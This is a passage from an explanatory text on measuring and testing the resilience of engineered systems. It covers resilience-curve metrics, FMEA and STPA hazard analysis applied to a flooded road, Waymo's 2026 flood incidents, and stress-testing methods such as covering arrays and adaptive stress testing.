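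The definition has spread a little. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), a follow-up by the same four researchers, treats early recovery and lasting recovery as separate goals for a controller. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) adopts the definition for wireless networks.

### Lowering the standard under stress

A fixed requirement can lead a system to act unwisely. For example, an underwater vehicle that must regain sight of its pipe within five seconds may have to dive faster than is safe if the water turns murky. Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, let the vehicle relax the requirement and restore it later.

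The designers set two versions of each requirement in advance, an optimal one and a minimal one, below which the behaviour is unacceptable. The vehicle should ideally regain contact within 5 seconds, and must do so within 15. For thrust, the optimal requirement is 100 newtons and the minimal one is 50. The current requirement always lies between these limits. When the vehicle's software detects a disturbance, it predicts where the available actions would lead and looks for the smallest weakening of the requirement that would let the vehicle meet it. When conditions improve, it tightens the requirement as far as it can. The size of a change is the difference between the vehicle's margins against the old and new requirements. For example, a thrust of 80 newtons is 20 short of a 100-newton requirement but 10 above a 70-newton one, so the weakening is 30.

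In 100 randomly generated simulations with thruster failures and murky water, this vehicle inspected an average of 86 metres of pipe, compared with 50 metres for a vehicle with fixed responses. Its results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 37 metres compared with 23. The simulations were favourable to the method in one respect, because the software predicted the vehicle's motion with a simple model that leaves out factors such as currents. Chu and colleagues also say the approach is a poor fit for hard safety constraints, such as avoiding collisions, where no weaker version of the constraint is acceptable.

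A system that can weaken its own requirement will rarely fail to meet it. Chu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring every run against the minimal requirement, which the vehicle can't change. Evaluators should do the same, and also check what share of the time the system operated under a weakened requirement.

### Measures from a resilience curve

Once the requirement is set, the resilience curve shows whether the system met it and by how much. Four measures describe most of the curve. The depth of loss is the distance from the normal level to the lowest point. The time to recover runs from the start of the drop to the return to normal, or to another stated level. The area lost is the area between the normal level and the curve, so a system that runs 10% below normal for one hour loses 10 percent-hours. The final level is where the curve settles, which may be below or above where it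 started.

In *RESMETRIC*, Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) present a program that calculates these measures and others, including the time spent below a threshold. They warn that the area under the curve, one of the most popular measures, can be the same for a deep, short dip and a shallow, long one.

Two systems can have the same total loss of performance even if only one of them falls below the lowest acceptable level. In an invented example, System A drops to 40% of normal performance and recovers linearly over 10 hours, so it loses ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percent-hours. System B drops to 90%, stays there for 30 hours and then returns to normal, so it also loses 10 × 30 = 300 percent-hours. If the lowest acceptable level is 80%, System B is acceptable throughout, but System A is unacceptable for the first 6.7 hours because it recovers only six percentage points an hour.

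System A does better under a different requirement. Suppose the service has to stay above 95%, except for outages of up to 12 hours. System A passes because it is below 95% for 9.2 hours, while System B fails because it is below 95% for 30 hours.

The same thing happens with smoother curves. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (Vogel and Langendörfer, 2026) considers a deviation that starts at a peak r₀ and shrinks exponentially at a rate k, and shows that its total over time is r₀/k. A peak of 60 that decays at 0.2 per hour and a peak of 10 that decays at one-thirtieth per hour both come to 300. The paper's argument is purely analytical and concerns risk rather than service, but the same arithmetic applies to service. According to the paper, anticipating trouble mainly lowers the peak, while adapting to it mainly speeds up the decay. A designer can't tell from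 the total alone which of these needs work.

Area lost is still the right measure when harm accumulates in proportion to the shortfall, as with undelivered parcels. It is misleading when harm begins only past a threshold. For example, a ventilator running at 40% for an hour is not equivalent to one running at 90% for six hours, although both lose 60 percent-hours.

### What recovery costs

Two underwater vehicles could have identical resilience curves, yet one could finish with half its battery left and the other with almost none. *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Das, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measures the greatest extra energy a system uses under a disturbance while still meeting its specification. In its examples, a fighter-jet model and a mobile robot, this amount changes with the starting state and the size of the disturbance.

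*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, the August 2026 study of simulated household robots, uses a broader measure than energy, called recovery cost. It covers the period from when a robot departs from its normal course until it returns to acceptable progress. At each step, the researchers count only how far its planning effort, physical effort, and accumulated setbacks and risks exceed those of undisturbed runs at the same stage of the same kind of task. They then divide the total by the work that remained when the trouble started. Among successful runs, disruptions raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3.

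The study has two other main measures. Instability, written β (unrelated to the β in the temporal-logic formula), is how much a small change in the instructions or conditions can upset the robot's progress. Stress capacity, the greatest severity the robot can handle, is on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for seven of the ten methods:

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
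|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 57.0% | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

The gap in success rate between Reflexion and CoPAL is well within the error margins of about four percentage points, unlike the gap in recovery cost. No method is best on every measure. CoPAL comes closest, but it needs more simulated steps than all but one of the other methods.

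The table also shows why the resilience measures should be read alongside the success rate. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost but fails more than 60% of its tasks. CycleVLA fails nearly 80%, yet its stress capacity is higher than Reflexion's. The researchers may calculate stress capacity too leniently. They compare several quantities, such as progress and recovery cost, with minimum standards, then average the worst few ratios. A robot that reaches 0.8 of one standard and 1.3 of another averages 1.05 and passes, despite missing the first standard.

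The researchers then modified a robot's control software three times, each time to improve one property. Feedback that helped the robot diagnose its own failures cut recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but the completion score under stress fell from 0.887 to 0.819. A record of finished and pending subtasks reduced step-to-step instability by 20%, but completion under stress fell from 0.903 to 0.750. A monitor that interrupted fruitless waiting raised completion under stress from 0.833 to 0.917, but recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. The unmodified robot's recovery cost ranged from 36.7 to 59.1 across the three comparisons, which suggests that the measure depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

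The researchers did all of this in simulation and leave open whether a robot's profile would be the same in a real kitchen. They also used a language model to rate how sensible and efficient the robot's actions were. These ratings feed into the instability measure, so inconsistent ratings could make a steady robot look erratic.

### How a ranking can reverse

The size of a loss depends on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose one taxi fleet normally completes 100 trips an hour and falls to 80 in a storm, while another normally completes 70 and falls to 63. The second fleet lost 10% of its normal level, compared with 20% for the first, but if the city needs 100 trips an hour, the second fell short by 37 trips and the first by only 20. A system that performs poorly on ordinary days has less performance to lose, so measuring it against its own past can overstate how well it handles a disruption.

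Normal performance also varies with the time of day and the season. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents for Real-time Congestion Management* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) accounts for this by comparing two runs of an AI agent managing a simulated power grid, one with interference in its measurements and one without. The loss is the area between the two runs' performance curves. The run without interference is about as fair a baseline as one can have, but it requires the same conditions to occur twice, which is usually possible only in a simulation.

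Even with this baseline, the ranking of disturbances depended on which quantity was used as the service level. When Tjhay and colleagues measured the agent's reward, random errors with a 40% chance of starting at each step did the most damage, an area of 146 per 1,000 steps, and errors that started at every step did about half as much. When they measured how far the grid's state strayed from the undisturbed run, errors at every step did the most damage and those at 40% were among the mildest.

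A trained attacker program did far more harm than either. It cut the agent's total reward and survival time to less than 30% of normal, yet its area was only 109 per 1,000 steps. This is probably because a run stops when the grid fails, so the calculation leaves out the hours of blackout that would follow.

The time window can have a similar effect. Take a third invented system, C, that drops to 95% and never regains the rest. After a day it has lost 120 percent-hours, against 300 for system A, so it looks more resilient. The two are level after 60 hours, and after a week C has lost 840, so a short window can miss the effect of permanent damage. The end of a recording can also make a system appear to fail when it didn't. The delivery drone that Chen and colleagues simulated never broke its height limit, but its worst score for lasting compliance was four seconds short, only because the log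 ended and left no time to comply.

Someone has to mark where a dip begins and ends within the window. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, argue that marking these boundaries by hand makes the results depend on the analyst. They trained programs on simulated wireless outages to mark the stages automatically. The best programs' errors in two overall resilience measures were below 1% on similar outages, but between about 2% and 10% on simulated storms at an airport, a kind of system not included in the training.

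Even when dips in performance are marked automatically, a resilience score can depend on the algorithm that marks them. Koenig and colleagues compared four programs that identify gases from the readings of ageing sensors. They scored each on whether its response to disruptions improved from one dip to the next. The program that never retrained got the highest score, although its accuracy was always below the 80% threshold and got worse over time. A self-updating program with much better accuracy got the lowest score. With another method of detecting dips, the score of the program that never retrained nearly doubled, and the self-updating program had no score because it had only one dip.

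### Single scores and profiles

Finally, the weights can change a ranking, and they are the easiest factor to overlook. Suppose an evaluator scores the earlier systems A and B on their lowest level (40 and 90) and on speed, where instant recovery earns 100 points and a 40-hour recovery earns none. A gets 75 for speed and B gets 25, so with equal weights both average 57.5. B leads by 64 to 54 if the lowest level counts for 60%, and A leads by 61 to 51 if it counts for 40%. The speed scale also affects the ranking. If zero points means a 60-hour recovery, B scores higher even with equal weights, by 70 to 61.7.

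Multiplying the measures, as some published indices do, only makes the weights harder to see. Koenig and colleagues include one such index in their program and caution that it has implicit weights. Most of its factors can't exceed 1, but the one for speed of recovery can take any value, so it can outweigh the rest.

Helfrich and colleagues argue that this problem has no technical fix. Any single score depends on preferences among its components, and different preferences favour different investments. They modelled networks that carry goods through a disruption and kept four goals separate: quick recovery, a long time before performance drops, a small total loss and a shallow worst point. The goals conflicted, most seriously where timing was involved. The conflict between holding out longer and recovering sooner depended partly on when the network used its reserves, and the size of the trade-offs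 varied widely between networks. Weights that suit one system therefore may not suit another.

A single score lets a buyer rank competing bids and gives an optimisation program a quantity to maximise. A profile, which reports the separate measures side by side, can leave the choice unclear and lets a vendor advertise whichever figure is best. The buyer can avoid most of these problems by fixing the measures and their limits before the test. Any system that misses a limit is rejected, however good its other figures are. If one of the remaining systems is at least as good as the others on every measure and better on at least one, the buyer can choose it without weighting the measures. If the remaining systems are better at different things, someone has to decide how many extra hours of recovery to accept in exchange for a smaller drop in performance. A profile makes it clear that this decision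 depends on the job and is not a property of the systems.

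## Finding the conditions that could defeat the system

A system can meet its resilience requirement and still be lost to a disturbance that the requirement omits. The sample requirement for the underwater vehicle covered currents, murky water and the loss of a thruster, but left out fishing nets. Two of the best-known methods for finding such gaps before testing are failure modes and effects analysis, which starts with parts that break, and system-theoretic process analysis, which starts with commands that would be dangerous.

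A flooded road shows the difference, because a car with no faults can still drive into the water. Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) on a rainy night towards half a metre of water in a dip under a railway bridge.

### Starting from parts that break

The American military issued a procedure for failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and carmakers now use the method routinely. Analysts list each part of the system and its purpose. For each part, they list the ways it can fail (its failure modes) and trace how each failure would affect neighbouring parts and then the whole vehicle. They also note the likely causes of each failure and any check that would catch it in time.

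They then give each failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10, for how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect. In the traditional version they multiply the three ratings and deal with the highest products first. With invented ratings, part of the table for the taxi might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect at the flooded road | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
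|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery housing | Cracked seal | Water reaches the battery and strands the car | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| Laser scanner | Film of water on its cover | The car registers the flood late or not at all | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Brakes | Worn pads | The car stops several metres too late | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| Data link | Signal drops out | The car never receives a flood warning | 7 | 5 | 2 | 70 |

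The cracked seal ranks first, although it's the rarest of the four failures, because nobody is likely to notice it until the car is in the water. The products can be misleading because the ratings are ranks, so a severity of 8 isn't twice a severity of 4. A failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection gets the same product as one rated 2, 10 and 3, although the first is rare but could kill someone and the second is a frequent nuisance. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product with a table that puts severity first.

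FMEA is thorough about hardware, and it supplies many of the basic events for a fault tree. But each row covers one failure at a time, and no row in this table covers a car that drives into the water with everything working. Analysts can also add rows for functions, such as "flood detection misses the water", which helps, but they are still looking for departures from the design. If the designers specified that the car should slow down for water, a car that slows down and then drives in has met the specification, so analysts have no failure to record.

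### Starting from unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, who ran the N-version experiment with Knight, later developed a four-step method at MIT called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). She treats an accident as a loss of control over what the system does, which can happen even when every part is working.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For the taxi, the losses might be an injury, a wrecked car and a delayed ambulance. One hazard is a car in water deep enough to stall or float it. Another is a car stopped where it blocks the road.

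Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The car's planning software commands the brakes and steering and receives data from the sensors. At the level above the car, an operations centre uses weather alerts and reports from the cars to decide which roads the fleet may use. Remote staff can tell a stuck car how to move. An FMEA of the car would usually leave out the people in the operations centre and the remote staff.

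In the third step the analysts take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For two of the commands in this example, they might write:

| | The car's software commands a stop | The operations centre closes a road to the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | The car slows for the water but drives in | Cars keep using a road that is flooding |
| Command given in the wrong circumstances | The car stops in the only passable lane | The closure sends cars onto a lower road |
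| Command given at the wrong time | The car brakes with its front wheels already in the water | The closure comes when cars are already in the dip |
| Command held too long or ended too soon | The car stays put while the water rises around it | The road reopens when the rain stops, but the creek is still rising |

Finally, analysts work out how each of these could happen. If the car slows but still drives into the water, its sensors may have picked up a flat, shiny surface that looks like wet asphalt. The software may have identified water but had no way to tell how deep it was, or applied a rule meant for puddles. It may also have given more weight to avoiding a collision with a truck close behind. Analysts also consider cases where the software commands a stop but the brakes don't respond, the only one of these scenarios that requires a broken part.

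For the same stretch of road, FMEA revealed the cracked battery seal, which someone working from commands could easily overlook. It also produced occurrence ratings that an engineer can later replace with measured failure rates. STPA revealed the puddle rule, the blocked lane and the road that reopens too soon, but it gives no probabilities and doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the truck.

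Both methods also depend on somebody thinking of floods. STPA depends on this a little less, because an analyst can write "the car does not stop when the road ahead is impassable" without having floods in mind, and that statement also covers sinkholes and collapsed bridges. But a test engineer will eventually need to know which impassable roads to build, and the statement doesn't specify them.

### Hazards without a fault

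Carmakers have a separate standard for hazards that arise when a system's intended function isn't good enough, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The International Organization for Standardization published this standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", including foreseeable misuse by people. Hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems fall under ISO 26262.

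Under ISO 21448, engineers look for combinations of an insufficiency and a triggering condition that cause harm. An insufficiency is a shortcoming in what the system can do or in what its designers specified. A triggering condition is a feature of the surroundings that exposes the insufficiency. At the railway bridge, sensors that cannot measure the depth of water are an insufficiency of performance, and a rule that only slows the car is an insufficiency of specification. The flooded dip exposes both, though neither would show on a dry road.

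The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers try to reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by improving the sensors or the rules, or by narrowing the operational design domain to exclude them. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving, running simulations and studying incidents, and add any they find to the known list.

Narrowing the operational design domain, for example to exclude flooded roads, is often the quickest fix. But to obey that limit, the car or its operations centre has to recognise a flooded road before the car reaches it, and poor recognition may have been the original problem.

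### Estimating what the list misses

Nobody can count the unknown scenarios, but a log of past disturbances does contain a clue to how often new ones will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. An engineer sorts the logged disturbances into types and counts the types that appear exactly once. If the log has n disturbances and N₁ of the types appear once, then

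P(the next disturbance is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / n

Suppose a taxi fleet has logged 1,000 disturbances, including 30 types seen only once. The chance that the next disturbance is of a new type is about 30/1,000, or 3%.

To see why, we can remove one entry from the log at random and treat it as the next disturbance. Its type is new only if none of the other 999 entries share it, which is true of 30 of the 1,000 entries. More generally, if type i makes up a share pᵢ of all disturbances, the expected number of types seen exactly once in a log of n disturbances is the sum of n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that a disturbance belongs to a type absent from the n − 1 before it. The engineer can therefore estimate this probability without knowing how many types exist or how common any of them is.

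The standard error of the estimate is roughly √(N₁(1 − N₁/n) + 2N₂) / n, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If 20 types appeared twice, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between about 1.4% and 4.6%.

The figure estimates how often new types of disturbance occur, not how dangerous they are. A fleet that logs 50 disturbances a day would meet one or two of a new type daily on average, and most of them may be harmless, such as a man in a dinosaur costume. The calculation also treats the entries as independent. If forty taxis meet the same flood in one afternoon and each adds an entry, flooding no longer looks rare even though the fleet has been through only one storm, so it would be better to count the storm once.

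The estimate no longer holds when the system moves to a new city, because the disturbances there come from a different mixture than those in the log. Suppose a fifth of the disturbances in the new city are of types that never occur in the old one, and the rest follow the old pattern. The chance that the next disturbance is of a type missing from the log is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%, instead of 3%. A longer log from the old city could not have revealed this difference.

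The engineer can recover by starting a second count in the new city. Suppose 18 of the first 100 disturbances there are of types that appear once in the new log and never in the old one. The estimate is 18%, with a wide margin of error, and it should fall as the new log grows. A second count matters for a company that keeps expanding, such as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo had reached 15 American cities by August, and its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for.

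The estimate also depends on how the engineer groups disturbances into types. If the log records a flooded underpass, an overflowing creek and a burst water main once each, they add three to N₁ as separate types but nothing as a single type, "water on the road". The same 1,000 entries might contain four types seen once under a broad grouping, for an estimate of 0.4%, or 200 under a narrow one, for an estimate of 20%. The estimate is zero if all events share one type and 100% if every event is its own type.

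No way of grouping disturbances is correct in itself, but some are more useful. One sensible rule is to put two disturbances in the same type only if the system needs the same abilities to handle both. For example, a burst water main and an overflowing creek may look alike to a car's cameras, but a weather alert warns only of the creek. As with the measures of resilience, the engineer should choose the rule before counting, because anyone who can choose the groups afterwards can get almost any answer.

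### Waymo's flooded roads

By the start of 2026, Waymo knew that flooding was a hazard. Futurism's *Christmas Break* reports that the company suspended rides in the San Francisco Bay Area on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning. Yet over the following months, its cars repeatedly drove into water.

On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo car got stuck in high water in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April, a second empty car entered a flooded road in the same city, and the water swept it into Salado Creek, where crews recovered it four days later (WPXI, *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a CNN investigation into another case, in which a passenger escaped through a window after a Waymo car drove into floodwater.

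Waymo gave its own account of the 20 April incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo said the general defect was that a car may slow but not stop when it detects such water on a faster road. It left the field for the cause blank and named no broken part.

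The condition was on the list, and the car recognised it, at least as a possibility, but its response was wrong. That error corresponds to the first cell of the STPA table. An FMEA confined to parts would not have included that error, and driving more miles to find unknown conditions would not have helped, because this one was already known.

The recall covered 3,791 cars, none of which had to visit a workshop. On the day of the accident, four days before its safety board decided on a recall, Waymo introduced weather-related controls and changed the cars' maps to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In the terms of ISO 21448, this narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars could operate, but left the insufficiency in place for the time being. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto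 a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report because Waymo had not yet described the final remedy, which was still in development.

### A storm that outran the warnings

The new limits could protect a car only if Waymo knew about the flood risk before the car reached the water. On 20 May, one month after the San Antonio accident, a storm dropped 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in two hours on a weather station near the centre of Atlanta, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). An empty Waymo car got stuck in the water. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*) that this happened before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert and before the company's other internal triggers could take effect.

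Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for a local newspaper, was riding in another Waymo robotaxi. By her account in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), the car got stuck three times, and a commute that should have taken 20 minutes took two and a half hours. It first tried to pull over in a flooded church car park, and a staff member had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stalled for five to ten minutes. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, which held more water, while other cars were getting through on the left.

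Flooding was on the list of conditions, but neither the company nor, it seems, the car recognised it in time. The car carrying Knudsen entered the water at normal speed, so it probably had not identified the water, unlike the San Antonio car, which slowed down. Waymo's sensor logs could confirm this inference, which rests on a passenger's account. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a Waymo spokesperson had described the recall problem as "specific to higher-speed roadways". Knudsen's ride met the water in a church car park, so the type "flooded lane on a faster road" was too narrow to cover the trouble the cars were having.

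Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a road floods 25 minutes after a cloudburst begins, the official alert comes after 30 minutes, and cars need 10 minutes to clear low roads. Some cars are exposed to flooding from minute 25 to minute 40. To prevent this, the operations centre has to act by minute 15, when rain is its only evidence. If one cloudburst in ten floods a road, nine in ten of these early closures will be unnecessary.

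Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after the storm, and then in Texas "out of an abundance of caution for the forecasted severe weather", as the company put it in Click2Houston's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). It eventually paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The final remedy was unfinished, and pausing service was the protection that depended least on a car's ability to recognise water.

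None of these floods clearly exposed Waymo to a condition that nobody had listed. A burst water main on a dry day might, since no weather control would keep cars away from it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to one, and the company did not answer. An outsider therefore can't tell whether burst mains were missing from Waymo's list or the company had kept its answer private.

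The three kinds of trouble need different remedies. If a condition is unlisted, engineers have to search more widely. If it is listed but the system doesn't recognise it in time, they need better sensors, earlier warnings or wider safety margins. If the system responds wrongly, they have to change the rule. It may take some work to find out which applies. When Waymo recalled its cars again in July, over freeway construction zones, it said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

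### Stopping in the wrong place

On 18 November a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. This time Waymo had tracked the approaching storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five still got stuck. Waymo suspended the service shortly after 11 in the morning.

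Several of these cars stopped at the water, which the San Antonio car had failed to do. One stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes, so other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes local reports that remote staff needed half an hour to move another car into the right-hand lane. It is unclear whether new software explains the difference from April. Either way, the stop command was now given in the wrong circumstances, which is the second row of the STPA table. A change that only made cars stop more readily for water would make this hazard more common.

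Five days later, with more heavy rain and coastal flooding forecast, Waymo halted its Bay Area service at four in the morning. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to keep roads "clear for first responders, emergency crews, and essential municipal operations". Taking the cars off the road kept them out of floodwater and out of the way of other vehicles, but riders had no service until the weather improved.

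## Testing for the point where performance collapses

After listing dangerous conditions, engineers still need to find out how severe a condition has to be, or what else has to go wrong at the same time, before the system fails. They can inject faults, raise one stress in steps, test combinations of conditions, or use a program to search for failures. These methods differ in the effort they take and in the failures they tend to miss.

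### Breaking something on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. They might cut the power to one of the underwater vehicle's thrusters, freeze its sonar reading or delay its navigation data by two seconds. This is useful when they already know which fault they want to test and need to check the response.

The tests should include correct signals that look like faults. If engineers had fed false, erratic altitude readings to Hakuto-R's software, its filter would have passed the test by rejecting them. A correct reading with a 3 km jump would have exposed the problem.

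The number of tests grows quickly because the timing of a fault matters. Suppose a vehicle has 20 possible faults, and each can occur at any of 100 moments in a mission. Testing each fault alone takes 2,000 runs. Testing every pair of different faults, each at its own moment, takes 190 × 100 × 100, or 1.9 million runs. *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software* describes programs that choose starting conditions and fault sequences for a simulated drone, so that not every combination has to be run. One of them is a genetic algorithm, which creates new tests from the earlier ones that caused the most trouble.

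### Raising one stress in steps

If one stress matters most, engineers can find the system's stress capacity by raising that stress until the system no longer meets its minimum requirement. Bisection is the quickest way to find this limit. Suppose the underwater vehicle keeps up its inspection rate in still water but not in a current of 2 metres per second. The engineers test it at 1 metre per second. If it passes, the limit lies between 1 and 2, so they test at 1.5 next. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it from 2 metres per second to about 2 millimetres per second.

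This precision requires tests without noise. If the vehicle passes by luck at a speed it usually can't handle, bisection discards the half of the range that contains the boundary and never returns to it. Engineers can reduce this risk by repeating each test and taking the majority result. At a speed where the vehicle gives the typical result 80% of the time, a single run is misleading one time in five, but the majority result of five runs is misleading only about one time in seventeen.

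Bisection also assumes that performance only worsens as stress rises. Suppose a taxi drives safely through water up to 15 cm deep and stops for anything over 30 cm, but mistakes the depths in between for wet asphalt, drives in and stalls. Engineers who test a dry road and a metre of water see two passes, so they have no boundary to look for. Going up in steps of 10 cm takes more tests but finds the failure at 20 cm. It is therefore sensible to start with a few evenly spaced tests, then bisect between any neighbouring pair that give different results.

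### Testing combinations

Suppose six factors affect the underwater vehicle: current, visibility, depth, debris, battery charge and thruster wear. With ten levels of each, there are a million (10⁶) combinations. At a minute per simulation, running them all would take nearly two years.

Changing one factor at a time takes only 55 tests, but it misses every failure that depends on a combination of two factors. The American standards institute NIST (2023) gives the example of a failure that occurs only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300.

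A covering array is a compact set of tests that includes every combination of levels for every pair of factors, or for every group of three or more if the engineers choose. Two factors with ten levels each have 100 combinations, and each test can include only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. The mathematician Charles Colbourn gives the general bound as vᵗ ≤ N, where v is the number of levels per factor, t is the number of factors in each combination and N is the number of tests. The bound is still 100 for six factors, which form 15 pairs, because each test covers one combination for every pair.

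Those 100 tests can still miss a failure that needs three factors. Any three factors have 1,000 combinations of levels, and 100 tests include at most a tenth of them. If the vehicle fails only at one exact combination of current, visibility and battery charge, the tests will probably miss it. They are more likely to catch a failure that occurs over a range of levels. If three levels of each factor produce the failure, there are 27 failing combinations, and 100 tests would include two or three of them on average.

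The number of factors to combine depends on how many it takes to cause a real failure. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) explains that if no failure needs more than a given number of factors, covering all combinations of that size is effectively the same as testing everything. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research on real software in which testing all pairs would have detected 70% of faults, all triples 90%, and all six-way combinations 100%. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule, and suggests that testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can provide high assurance for autonomous vehicles. For the underwater vehicle, five-way coverage would take at least 100,000 tests, still a tenth of the full million.

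Researchers observed this rule in the software they examined, and it may not hold for a vehicle in open water. Factors such as current also vary continuously, so a failure can fall between two tested levels. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) combines covering arrays for discrete factors with automated search for continuous ones.

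### Treating the environment as an opponent

The methods above mostly fix the conditions before a run starts. During a run, though, a pedestrian may change direction many times while a car's sensor errors keep changing, so the number of possible sequences of events is enormous. Adaptive stress testing treats the environment as an opponent and searches for likely sequences that make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to software that prevents aircraft collisions.

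At each step of a simulated run, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a change in the pedestrian's speed. The system under test responds, and the simulator reports how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The program earns rewards as follows:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose. This is a penalty, and it is larger for less likely disturbances.
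- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d measures how far the system was from failing.

The program then starts again and gradually learns which choices bring the highest total. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the highest total is the most likely path to failure, provided the bonus is large enough that any path ending in failure scores higher than any path that doesn't.

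Suppose a simulated car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In one, the pedestrian drifts slightly off course three times, each with probability 0.05. In the other, the pedestrian walks normally for two steps, each with probability 0.5, and then leaps in front of the car, with probability 0.00001. The log rewards add up to −9.0 for the drift and −12.9 for the leap, so the program selects the drift, which is 50 times likelier. Without the log rewards, it might report only leaps, which no car could avoid.

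Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and returns most often to promising branches, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. The aircraft software was a sealed program whose internal state they couldn't read, so they had the search choose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search could replay any situation and continue from there.

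The software was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found no failures.

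Lee and colleagues started from situations likely to lead to a near-collision and then searched for disturbances that would cause one. Many of the resulting paths were extremely improbable. These figures therefore do not mean that the software fails 18% of the time. Measuring how often it fails requires other methods.

In one failure, the software told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all three received the same instruction and flew towards one another without gaining any vertical separation. The software coordinated aircraft in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. Tests with only two aircraft could not have revealed this problem. The development team already knew about it, so the search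 only confirmed it.

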